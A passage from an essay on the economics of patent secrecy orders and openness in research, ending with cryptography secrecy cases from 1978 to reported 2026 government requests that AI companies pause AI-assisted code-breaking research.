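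Neither study estimates p₁, p₂ or H. Historians could learn something about them from captured documents, or by checking when foreign engineers came up with the same inventions. They would still have to judge what the adversary would have done if it had known about the inventions earlier.

The evidence on follow-on invention is much better, but it is measured in patents and citations, not money. The 13-point fall in the chance of a citation that Gross found and the 41 percent loss in the peacetime study could represent a few valuable inventions or many trivial ones. Any research that moved to other subjects also had value.

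Owners' losses are also hard to add up, because they can be partly a competitor's gain, as when a secrecy order keeps a chemical off the market and a competitor sells a substitute. Gross therefore calls the effect on overall welfare ambiguous, even where the owner clearly suffered. Compensation shifts the loss from the inventor to the taxpayer.

Foreign patents are a clearer loss. An American inventor who files abroad within a year can keep the American filing date, which decides who came first. According to the patent office's notice in the Federal Register (2012), an inventor whose order ends after that year can still apply abroad but loses the earlier date, and somebody else may have filed or published in the meantime.

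Neither study measured duplicated work. Until a secrecy order ended, according to Gross, wartime examiners could not formally notify another inventor that the secret application had come first. That inventor might have spent years on a problem somebody had already solved. Citation counts can hide this waste, because a duplicate that differs enough to earn its own patent may cite the secret one and look like a follow-on invention.

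### Did the affected fields grow more slowly?

If secrecy seriously damaged research as a whole, one might expect to see the damage in the fields with the most orders. The table shows the share of applications that officials ordered secret in five of the most affected patent classes, counting only applications that eventually became patents. Unlike Gross's main estimates, it includes the Manhattan Project.

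| Patent class | Ordered secret, 1939–45 | Highest share in any year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactions | 75% | 91% |
| Cryptography | 45% | 71% |
| Radar and other directional radio | 38% | 61% |
| Synthetic resins and rubber | 29% | 62% |
| Hydrocarbon chemistry | 26% | 52% |

After the war, patenting grew fast in the patent classes most affected by secrecy orders. Gross takes this as a sign that the orders may have had a limited effect on total invention, but does not draw a firm conclusion.

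One reason is that these classes were already growing faster before the secrecy orders. Suppose patenting grew by 8 percent a year in a heavily affected field and by 4 percent elsewhere, both before and after the war. The orders may have done no harm, or wartime discoveries might have raised the field's growth to 10 percent without them. In the second case, secrecy could have lowered growth by 2 percentage points a year without any visible slowdown.

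The other reason is that there is no good comparison group. The government put its wartime research money into many of the same fields it kept secret, so classes with orders differed from those without in more than secrecy. Inventors who left the affected fields may also have moved into the unaffected ones and raised the numbers there. The war also disrupted research everywhere, and total patent applications had fallen by nearly half by 1943.

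Gross also warns that the total effect could be worse in future. A programme that ran at the 1943 rate for a decade might do damage that doesn't show up in the wartime figures.

The evidence partly confirms the officials' fears of August 1945. The findings on patent owners and follow-on invention fit their worries about inventors concealing their work and technology spreading more slowly. But the growth figures can neither confirm nor rule out their fear that technical progress would slow overall.

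### Who may gain from secrecy

Some firms may be better off under a secrecy policy. Secrecy gives a firm less to build on, but it also keeps rivals from building on that firm's inventions. Gross suggests this could suit established firms, which can earn money from their existing products for longer if new competitors are slow to appear. Firms that protect their work as trade secrets may also gain, since they lose little when the government withholds patents, while competitors that depend on patents lose a lot.

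The estimates for large firms are too imprecise to show that any of them benefited. If some did, their gains would come largely at the expense of competitors and customers, so those gains would not count in favour of secrecy as a military advantage would.

This also complicates Gross's suggestion that American firms and regulators may have fairly similar interests when the threat is foreign competition. An established firm might welcome an order that keeps a domestic rival's invention secret, whatever the foreign threat. A government that asked only an industry's leading firms about the harm from secrecy could underestimate it.

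### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy orders is that the government can lift a mistaken order but can't take back a published patent. Patents are also unusually useful to an adversary because they have to explain how to make the invention. Waiting until a war begins to impose orders would be too late for many inventions, since "inventions useful in war are made and developed during times of peace", according to a House report that Nestor quotes.

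The measured harm also looks small next to what was at stake in the Second World War. Gross found no detectable loss of follow-on invention for the secret patents as a whole. The government could still use the inventions itself, and owners offered it at least 5,957 of them, more than half of the total, according to Army lists. If the orders delayed one important enemy weapon by a few months, that could easily outweigh several hundred missing patents.

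Secrecy orders may keep some inventions in the patent system. A contractor doing classified work could not publish it even without an order. With an order, the contractor can file an application, establish priority over later inventors, and receive a patent when the secrecy ends.

These arguments are strongest for wartime orders on weapons with few civilian uses, and they weaken the longer an order lasts. A mistaken order does limited harm only if officials lift it, which they have seldom done. Even lifting it may not undo the damage, since follow-on invention did not catch up after release in either study.

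The wartime reviewers also had no clear reason to consider the harm to American research. One of them recorded two criteria, an invention's bearing on the war and its value to the enemy, and neither covers that harm. Officials who consider only the benefits of secrecy will probably impose some orders that do more harm than good, even if the programme as a whole is justified.

Keeping radar secret in 1943 was probably a good decision. There is much less reason to be confident that keeping a synthetic resin secret for five years was justified, or that a peacetime order is still justified in its tenth year.

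### Orders for economic security

In 2011, a U.S. House subcommittee raised the possibility of using secrecy to protect American business. The patent office publishes most applications 18 months after filing, but it then took about three years on average to process one. The subcommittee worried that foreign competitors could read an application, design around the invention, and take the market before the inventor had raised money.

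In a Federal Register notice in April 2012, the patent office asked for public comments on whether a new kind of secrecy order should cover inventions whose disclosure would harm "economic security". The subcommittee understood this term to mean making sure that the United States benefits first from inventions conceived there. The office took no position, but warned that the owner of such an invention might be unable to export any product that used it.

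Most of the recorded responses were hostile. Gross summarises three from professional and industry groups:

- The Intellectual Property Owners Association said the orders would deprive inventors of technical information.
- The American Intellectual Property Law Association said they would prevent firms from selling inventions that competitors could easily observe or take apart.
- The American Bar Association said they would discourage research or drive it out of the patent system, a concern that the Intellectual Property Owners Association shared.

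Groups representing research universities also opposed the idea, according to Research Professional News (2012). In IPWatchdog (2012), a patent practitioner argued that the orders would deny patents to the most valuable inventions and so leave them open to copying. The practitioner agreed that early publication was a problem, because appealed applications took more than seven years on average, and suggested studying whether to keep all applications unpublished until the office grants a patent.

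Many of these critics earn their living from patents, so their opposition is not surprising. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigns against government secrecy, reached a similar conclusion. In FAS's *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for "Economic Security"* (2012), Steven Aftergood objected that almost any invention could affect economic security, and that inventors can judge the worth of their inventions better than officials can.

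Aftergood preferred existing options. An applicant can ask the patent office not to publish an application before it grants the patent, or can pay for a faster examination that aims to finish within a year. An applicant who chooses the first option must promise not to file in countries that publish applications at 18 months, which is a serious drawback for a firm worried about foreign competitors. But a secrecy order would also block foreign patents, and it would withhold the American patent too.

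The case for secrecy is much weaker here than for weapons because the harm from disclosure is mostly lost sales. The inventor already has a strong reason to prevent that loss, and a secrecy order could cause the same loss by keeping the product off the market.

The proposal does not seem to have had any effect. The legal test for a secrecy order, as Nestor described it in 2026, is still whether disclosure would be detrimental to national security.

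## Do other changes in openness point the same way?

A secrecy order withholds the patent document, bars the inventor from discussing the invention and delays the exclusive right. Economists have also studied events that changed only one or two of these things. Later inventors generally produced more when they could see more of earlier work, though the gains were mostly smaller than the losses in the secrecy-order studies. In studies of trade secret law, however, firms spent more on research when the law protected their secrets better.

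### Publishing applications sooner

The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 required the US patent office to publish applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Until then, applications had stayed unpublished for about three and a half years on average. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle invention.

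Inventors who did not seek foreign patents could opt out of early publication. According to Georgia Tech, about 85 percent of these inventors disclosed anyway. Most of them evidently saw little danger in it, though some may have just accepted the default.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 US patents with their European "twins", patents on the same inventions at the European Patent Office. That office published at 18 months both before and after the American rule changed, so the twins show how citations would have developed without the change. Relative to their twins, US patents under the new rule received 5.7 percent more citations in the five years after publication and 14.7 percent more in ten years. They received fewer in the first three years, probably because the count for patents under the old rule began at grant, when citations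 tend to jump.

The working paper estimates the time gained at about two years, while the published article by Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimates it at about a year and a half.

US patents also took 25 to 29 percent less time to collect their early citations. That time runs from filing, and nobody can cite an unpublished application, so some of the drop follows automatically from earlier publication. The ten-year count avoids this problem by starting at publication, but it has a milder one. A count that starts 18 months after filing covers an earlier part of an invention's life than one that starts after three and a half years. If inventions attract more citations while they are new, some of the 14.7 percent comes from the timing of the count.

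Earlier publication probably spread knowledge between firms. Examiners add many citations, and earlier publication may have let them find applications sooner. If that alone explained the increase, firms' citations of their own earlier patents should also have risen, but those citations hardly changed. Patents granted within 18 months, which the rule did not affect, also showed no increase.

The comparison may understate the benefit, because the European office had already published the same inventions, mostly in English. Publishing them again in the United States still made a difference. The effect was larger when the researchers used Japanese twins and close to zero for inventions already in a central international database, which suggests that some published inventions were still hard to find.

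Hegde and colleagues also found that firms in fields with slow patent grants, which gained most from the rule, increased their research spending. A firm whose patents came out about 16 months sooner than average raised its spending by 4 percent. This contradicts the Nobel laureates' prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the citation result because the slow fields included digital communications, where the dot-com boom and crash were also changing research budgets.

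*Patents and Knowledge Diffusion* (Baruffaldi and Simeth, 2020) studied the same law by comparing patents filed just before and just after 29 November 2000. Inventions filed only weeks apart should differ little except in when the patent office published them. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) cites this work among the evidence that early disclosure increases and speeds up follow-on invention. But all of these studies rely on the same change in the law, so they don't independently confirm one another.

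### Less duplicated work

Lück and colleagues, who studied the 18-month rule, came close to measuring duplicated work, which the secrecy-order studies left out. They counted how often examiners objected to a later application because an earlier patent showed the idea was not new or was obvious.

The main comparison used patents filed within a month of the change by owners who sought no foreign protection. Patents under the new rule led to 10 to 13 percent fewer such objections in the United States and 5 to 10 percent fewer in Europe. Across all three methods, the fall was between 2.9 and 14.3 percent. The European figures are more reliable because the American records begin only in 2008 and miss most of the early objections.

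Hegde and colleagues found a similar pattern in how closely patents resembled later ones in the same field. The most similar pairs became about 2 percent less alike, while typical pairs became about 12 percent more alike. Inventors seem to have borrowed more from one another while avoiding repeating what others had already done.

But a drop in objections doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in wasted research. An inventor who discovers a rival's application just before filing may give up on a patent after doing all the research. Early publication would then save the legal fees and the examiner's time, but the research would still be wasted.

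### Do inventors read patents?

The legal scholars who doubt that patents teach much point to guarded drafting by attorneys. They also argue that engineers have a legal reason not to read patents, because a firm that knew about a patent risks being found to have infringed it wilfully. One of these scholars, Roin, wrote in 2005 that patent disclosures play "an insignificant role in promoting R&D spillovers", meaning benefits to other people's research.

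Surveys suggest that the effect of openness depends on the field. Inventors in chemistry estimated that reading patents saved them 25 hours on average, compared with 8 hours in process engineering, 5 in mechanical engineering and 3 in electrical engineering. One possible reason is that chemical patents often print the molecule's structure, which is hard to obscure.

The antibiotic Zithromax shows how much chemists can learn from a patent. By 1980 the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds, looking for a better relative of erythromycin, and was close to giving up. Its chemists then came across a patent from the Yugoslav firm Pliva for a molecule with the properties they wanted. They modified the molecule and applied for their own patent six months after Pliva's came out. Pfizer later licensed Pliva's patent, and the drug's annual sales peaked at $2 billion.

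*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) recounts this story and gives a more systematic test of the value of reading patents. Before the Internet, inventors had to visit the patent office or one of a few designated libraries to search the full text of US patents. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and the patent office added more until every state had one in 1997. The researchers compared the areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 other libraries, usually in the same state, that held government documents.

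After a patent library opened, local inventors filed about 3.2 more successful applications a year per 100,000 people, an increase of 18 percent, though the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 35 percent. With other comparison groups, the researchers found increases of 8 to 20 percent. When they used places that got a patent library later as controls for places that got one earlier, the increase was 13 percent.

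Libraries applied for the role themselves, and some may have applied because they expected local research to grow. But patenting near the new libraries was not rising unusually fast beforehand, and a librarian would have had to predict the timing of that growth well.

The details suggest that inventors learned from the documents:

- The increase was largest in chemistry, where patents are most informative.
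- More than half of it came from patents containing words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere.
- Established inventors and teams increased their patenting by 22 percent and new teams by 25 percent. If the libraries had mainly helped inventors to meet, new teams should have gained much more.

In an early version of the study, Furman and colleagues also reported that the benefit disappeared once the Internet arrived, as one would expect if the libraries helped mainly by providing access.

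Patents with words new to American patenting as a whole did not increase. The libraries apparently helped inventors catch up with ideas from elsewhere, but there is no sign that they led to entirely new ones. The sceptics are therefore right that many patents teach little, particularly in electronics, but some patents do teach inventors something. Chemistry was also among the fields with the most wartime secrecy orders, so those orders hid some of the patents most worth reading.

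### When scientists lost touch with the other side

The First World War reduced contact between scientists as well as access to journals. Journals from enemy countries arrived late or not at all, and international conferences stopped or admitted scientists from only one side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the opposing camp fell by about 85 percent. Citations to that camp's pre-war papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the newer work rather than refusing to credit the enemy for political reasons.

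The researchers measured the damage by comparing fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work much more heavily than American biologists had. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in top journals fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Fields that lost access to foreign research also produced less work worthy of a Nobel nomination and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

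The war also disrupted research in many other ways, so the result depends on whether those disruptions affected the two kinds of field equally. The finding held when the researchers compared scientists within the same camp and broad field, and when they left out chemists, the group most involved in weapons work. They also found no sign in obituaries that scientists who relied on foreign research died at a higher rate.

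Scientists who had relied on the most cited 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 or 5 percent. Scientists of above-average productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest. If inventions work in the same way, a few secrecy orders on outstanding inventions could do more harm to later research than many orders on ordinary ones. Officials who choose important inventions for secrecy would then do the most harm.

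### When secrecy encourages research

A firm may invest more in research if it can keep the results to itself. Trade secret law helps by letting it sue people who steal or leak confidential information. Png found that stronger state laws increased research spending, and that patenting fell in some sectors. *Keeping Invention Confidential* (Cunningham and Kapacinskaite, 2025) summarises Png's findings and also cites *Visibility of technology and cumulative innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2019) for the increase in research.

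Cunningham and Kapacinskaite studied hydraulic fracturing, in which firms pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. Some states make firms list every ingredient of the fluid unless they can justify keeping it secret, so the researchers could count the secret ingredients at each well. A 2016 federal law strengthened trade secret protection, which mattered most in states where protection had been weak. In those states, the share of wells with a secret ingredient rose by 22 percentage points. Firms also used more secret ingredients that were new to them, although these remained rare, at about 1 percent.

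Firms did not seem to be hiding things they would otherwise have disclosed, since there was little sign that they used fewer new ingredients openly or replaced patents with secrets. The law may therefore have encouraged new inventions, but the researchers call their evidence for this indirect. The law also did not clearly make the secret ingredients more productive. A summary in INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, has the headline "Stronger Trade Secret Laws Help", which omits these caveats.

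Laws that restrict where people work seem to have a different effect. Some American courts have let employers stop a worker from joining a rival because the worker would "inevitably disclose" trade secrets there. Hsu, Barankay and Contigiani (2018) compared inventors in states that adopted this doctrine with inventors elsewhere, and found that it reduced innovation, measured by patents. But some of the fall may reflect employers who had less need to patent because their staff could not leave.

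None of this makes a good case for secrecy orders. A firm with a trade secret can sell products that use it, share it with a partner under contract, and publish it whenever that becomes more profitable. These freedoms make the secret worth investing in, and a secrecy order removes most of them. The trade secret studies also mainly measure what the owners did. Owners could spend more on research while other firms, which now see less of that research, invent less.

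### What the owner gains from openness

Firms often publish scientific papers that their rivals can read. Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, asked whether firms gain when outsiders build on these papers. Firms' patents cited only 7 percent of their own papers in the study. For another 33 percent, the firm's patents cited outside research that had built on the paper.

IBM's discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 is an extreme case. Sixteen IBM patents cite the original paper, and another 563 cite research by outsiders that followed from it. Shvadron estimates that the first group was worth $146 million to the company and the second about $1.9 billion.

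A promising discovery attracts both outside researchers and more money from the firm that made it, so outside research and the firm's investment would rise together even if neither caused the other. To get around this, Shvadron looked at papers that happened to share a journal issue with work by prominent scientists. Those issues drew more readers, so the other papers in them got extra attention for reasons unrelated to their quality. When this led to more outside research, the firm later did more science, had more success with patents and kept more of its research staff. This method fails if editors group papers by topic, because a fashionable subject would then attract the prominent authors, the readers and the investment.

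The benefits were larger where the firm held patents or other rights in the area. A secrecy order would deny an invention's owner both the outside research and the patent. Neither study of secrecy orders measured this loss.

### Reading, talking and exclusive rights

The table compares what each change did to the three things a secrecy order restricts.

| Change | Reading the document | Talking to the inventor | Exclusive rights |
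|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Blocked | Blocked | Postponed |
| Publication at 18 months | Sooner | Somewhat easier | Slightly stronger |
| New patent library | Easier | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| First World War and boycott | Much harder | Much harder | Not the main change |
| Stronger trade secret law | Less to read in some sectors | Riskier for staff | Stronger for secrets |
| "Inevitable disclosure" doctrine | Little direct change | Harder when staff cannot move | Stronger for employers |

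The libraries best isolate the effect of reading patents, because patent rights were the same everywhere and the libraries made inventors of distant patents no easier to meet. The 18-month rule isolates it less well, because it also let patent owners claim royalties for the time between publication and grant, and helped potential partners find them. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical licensing deals came about 10 months sooner under the rule. Reading a published application can therefore lead to direct contact with its owner.

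None of these cases isolates the effect of conversation between researchers. The wartime break also cut off access to journals, and the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine also changed employers' power over their staff. In the peacetime secrecy data, citations from nearby owners did not detectably fall, which is weak evidence that personal contact can replace documents.

### Are the secrecy-order estimates large?

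Some of these studies report gains from openness and others report losses from secrecy. A gain of 14.7 percent from earlier publication corresponds to a smaller percentage loss from taking it away:

0.147 / 1.147 = 0.13

The next table puts the main results on this footing.

| Change | What researchers counted | Loss when knowledge is less open |
|---|---|---|
| Publication about two years later | Citations over ten years | 13% |
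| No patent library nearby | Local patents | 15% |
| Break with enemy science | Papers in top journals | 30% |
| Long wartime secrecy, owners who were not contractors | Citations | Roughly 25% |
| More than three years of peacetime secrecy | Citations to antecedent patents | 29–41% |

The wartime figure is a rough one, from dividing the estimated loss of 1.2 citations per patent by the average of 4.5.

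The wartime orders are most comparable to the 18-month rule, since both changed the publication date by around two years. The loss for affected owners was about twice as large under the wartime orders. That is plausible, because the orders also stopped inventors from discussing their inventions, while the inventions in the study of the 18-month rule were already public in Europe. But the wartime estimate is imprecise, so the difference could also be due to chance.

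The peacetime estimate is at the top of the range, close to the effect of the break between warring countries' scientists, but the two percentages describe losses on very different scales. The secrecy order reduced citations to a few older patents close to the hidden invention, while the war reduced the output of whole fields. A large percentage loss is easier to believe close to a hidden invention than across a whole science, especially if some of the missing research moved elsewhere.

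The other evidence therefore fits a loss of about a third better than a loss of 41 percent, but it is consistent with both. It would be harder to reconcile with the view that secrecy does no harm because nobody reads patents.

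## What happened when secrecy reached cryptography research?

Cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, relies on outsiders trying to break its methods. Designers usually cannot prove that a cipher is secure, so people come to trust it after many capable researchers have attacked it and failed. Secrecy therefore does extra harm in this field, because it hides an invention from people who would find its flaws as well as those who would improve on it.

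Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, used one of its models to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one key. Neither attack affected systems in use, so HAWK's designers learned of the weakness before anyone depended on the scheme.

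Publication also lets outsiders check the attacks. The cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovers the keys, but that a modest speed-up, like the attack on AES, is much harder to check. A computer-checked proof helps, but often a human expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what its author intended.

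Officials ordered 45 percent of wartime cryptography patent applications secret. Since the 1970s the government has also tried to restrict civilian research through secrecy orders, voluntary review of papers and, according to press reports in 2026, requests to AI companies. These are individual cases, and nobody has measured their effect on later research.

### The orders of 1978

Until the 1970s, governments held most of the expertise in cryptography. In the United States, it was mainly at the National Security Agency (NSA), which designs codes for the military and breaks foreign ones. According to *Keeping Secrets*, a history of early academic cryptography, the agency feared that public knowledge of the subject would severely hamper its intelligence work. The academics thought businesses also needed good ciphers because society was coming to depend on computers.

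An early dispute concerned RSA, a cipher that lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a private key read it. In 1977 an NSA employee warned its three inventors that presenting it at a conference might violate a 1954 law on munitions. According to Landau's 1988 article *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, the agency maintained that the employee had acted alone.

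Diffie and Landau (2002) recall that the government also sought broader powers over cryptography, like those the Department of Energy claimed over atomic energy, where information could be "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The government did not get these powers, and public-key cryptography, which includes RSA, now secures internet commerce.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, invented an encryption device to protect computers from intruders. The university's research foundation applied for a patent in 1977, and several months later the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the NSA's request. Davida protested, the university's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation, which had paid for the research, and newspapers covered the dispute. The government lifted the order after two months and called it a "bureaucratic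 snafu".

That explanation is plausible, because senior officials often took little part in such decisions. The House Committee on Government Operations found in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the heads of defence agencies had delegated their power to request secrecy orders to officials far below them.

The committee also found that agencies were misapplying the law. It read the law to mean that when a government agency owns an interest in an invention, only that agency may request a secrecy order. Under that reading, the NSA had no right to request one for Davida's device if the National Science Foundation owned an interest in it.

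Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received a secrecy order the same spring. He and three partners had developed a voice scrambler to keep telephone and radio conversations private, and they hoped to sell it to the public. They also went to the press, and the government lifted the order in October 1978, after about six months. The delay probably mattered more to them than Davida's did to him, because he was a university professor and they had a product ready to sell.

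Publicity seems to have helped in both cases. Without it, an order could stay in force years after the invention was declassified, as in a case the House committee describes. In 1963 the patent office imposed an order on radar-absorbing tiles used in a military aircraft. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because destroying the classified scrap would have cost around $650,000, but the secrecy order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

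Neither cryptography case reveals much about follow-on invention. Davida remained active in the field and soon joined a national panel on cryptography. The orders were also short, and the peacetime study found no detectable loss of citations for orders lasting less than a year. The cases do show that the government used its power against devices meant to protect people in its own country. Keeping a good cipher off the market may help an agency that listens to foreign communications, but it also leaves domestic users easier to spy on.

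### Asking to see papers first

Secrecy orders could not stop academics from publishing if they did not apply for a patent. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, told them that open publication was harming the agency's mission and proposed a dialogue. He also warned that the agency might ask Congress for new powers if the two sides could not agree.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in response. After a year of meetings, the group proposed in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could suggest changes or deletions, or ask an author not to publish.

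The agency also had influence through research funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation refused a grant to Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, because the NSA was worried about the implications for national security. The NSA sought to pay for such research itself, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The dispute was later settled, but academics who hoped for future grants had a reason to cooperate with the review.

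Davida, a member of the study group, dissented from its proposal. He thought private businesses' poor protection against electronic spying was a greater danger to national security than open research, and that the NSA would remain effective only if cryptography could progress.

Voluntary review was a much milder restriction than a secrecy order. Authors could legally refuse to take part, and those who took part could still publish against the agency's advice. The effects of voluntary review are also harder to see, because a secrecy order leaves a file at the patent office, but others might never learn that an author had quietly weakened or withdrawn a paper, or that a cautious researcher had never begun a project.

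### An order on research that was already public

In the mid-1980s Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, computer scientists at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that proves it. A password lacks this protection, because anyone who sees it can use it later.

The scheme relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Take a simplified version with a small public number, 77. In practice the number would be the product of two primes of about 75 digits each, and nobody using the scheme would know the primes. A cardholder has a secret number, say 10, and publishes the remainder when its square is divided by 77, which is 23. Each round then has three steps:

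1. The cardholder picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36.
2. The checker asks, at random, either for the random number or for its product with the secret.
3. If the checker asks for the product, the cardholder sends 60. The checker confirms that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder when divided by 77. Both leave 58.

An impostor can prepare for either question but not both, so fails half the time. The chance of surviving 20 rounds is less than one in a million. The checker never learns the secret, because a new random number disguises it each time. The real scheme uses several secrets at once and, according to Landau, was about a hundred times faster than rivals based on RSA. This made it practical for cards with a computer chip.

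The inventors applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. That summer they presented the work at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, and at two large conferences in California. On 6 January 1987, three days before its deadline to act, the patent office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request.

The order required the three Israelis to warn every American who knew about the research that they could face two years in prison for disclosing it. They also had to give the patent office the names of all the foreigners who knew. Shamir had submitted a paper on the scheme to a conference in New York, so he wrote to tell the organisers that they had to destroy their copies.

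The organisers told their colleagues, scientists at Bell Labs called influential people, and a reporter at The New York Times prepared a story. Landau thinks the most effective help came from the NSA, although the agency would not admit to any role. The government lifted the order within weeks, officially because the inventors were not American citizens.

The secrecy order does seem to have been a mistake. The application mentioned "potential military applications", so the patent office had to send it to all the defence agencies. According to Landau, the Army's reviewers did not know that the inventors were foreign or that the work was already public. The House committee had noted in 1980 that the patent office could try to talk an agency out of an order on a published invention. That safeguard failed here, even though hundreds of people had probably heard the talks.

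The inventors presented their paper at the New York conference in May 1987, and other researchers later built many identification and signature schemes on the same idea. The secrecy order was brief and came too late to hide anything, so this case doesn't show that such orders are harmless to later research.

All three orders ended quickly, but they are a poor guide to secrecy orders in general. Landau reports that in the 1980s the patent office was issuing about 350 new orders a year and receiving about fifty petitions for relief, so most recipients evidently accepted their orders. An inventor who quietly obeyed an order on a cryptographic device would not appear in any of these accounts.

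### The requests of 2026

In 2026 the government was worried about attacks on ciphers, which AI models had become good at finding. Some of what happened is on the record, but the accounts of a pause in research are based on unnamed sources.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They do not mention a pause or a request for one.

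The government had announced the discoveries on 2 December in two notices. In one, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in the other, three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies named no affected algorithm, so outsiders cannot check whether this is the case.

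The New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request by the next day.

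Reuters went further on 6 December, in a story republished as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two unnamed sources said that Google had also paused, and that the NSA was considering several rules:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings in AI-backed code-breaking.
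- AI companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its questions. OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement.

On the same day, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, on the news site Axios, that the administration had asked the companies to pause. VandeHei named no sources and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused, whereas Reuters' sources said that all three had. VandeHei also wrote that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

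The request is probably real, since three news organisations reported it, although they may have shared some sources. The extent of the pause is less certain. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, but the company published new results on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for quantum-resistant encryption, on 30 November. Either the pause did not cover all cryptography, or it allowed the company to publish work it had already finished.

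OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to a public confirmation. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies carried out such sensitive work and who saw the results, but he did not say that the government had ordered anything.

### A request is not an order

None of these reports describes a secrecy order or any other legal order. The Invention Secrecy Act applies to patent applications, so it gives the NSA no obvious power over a mathematical attack that a company never tries to patent. If the NSA only made a request, the company could legally refuse.

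Refusing might still harm a company. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, a company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next model has a strong reason to agree. Academics were in a similar position around 1980, when Inman asked for their cooperation and mentioned legislation as the alternative.

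An informal request to pause research can also restrict more than a secrecy order. An inventor under an order may continue the research in private, but a company that agrees to a pause stops it. The company lacks even the weak legal protections that come with an order.

The proposed clearances would be a bigger change. The government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but according to Geo News it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The clearances would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research.

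### Should the search for weaknesses slow down?

The best reason for a pause is that secrecy may not be enough. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. China could not steal attacks that the companies had not yet found. A pause would also give users time to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses do not affect the federal standards for these methods.

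Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, disagrees with slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but she distinguishes this from slowing discovery. She argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open research and determined attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies.

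Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in the field thriving, but her distinction is still useful. Companies can report a weakness privately and withhold the method while users replace the affected systems. If companies stop looking for weaknesses, the weaknesses remain, and defenders don't know which systems to replace first. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, which suggests they had doubts about a long pause even as they restricted their findings.

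The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right in the long run, but a delay could still be valuable because many users could switch to safer methods if a rival needed an extra six months to find the same attack.

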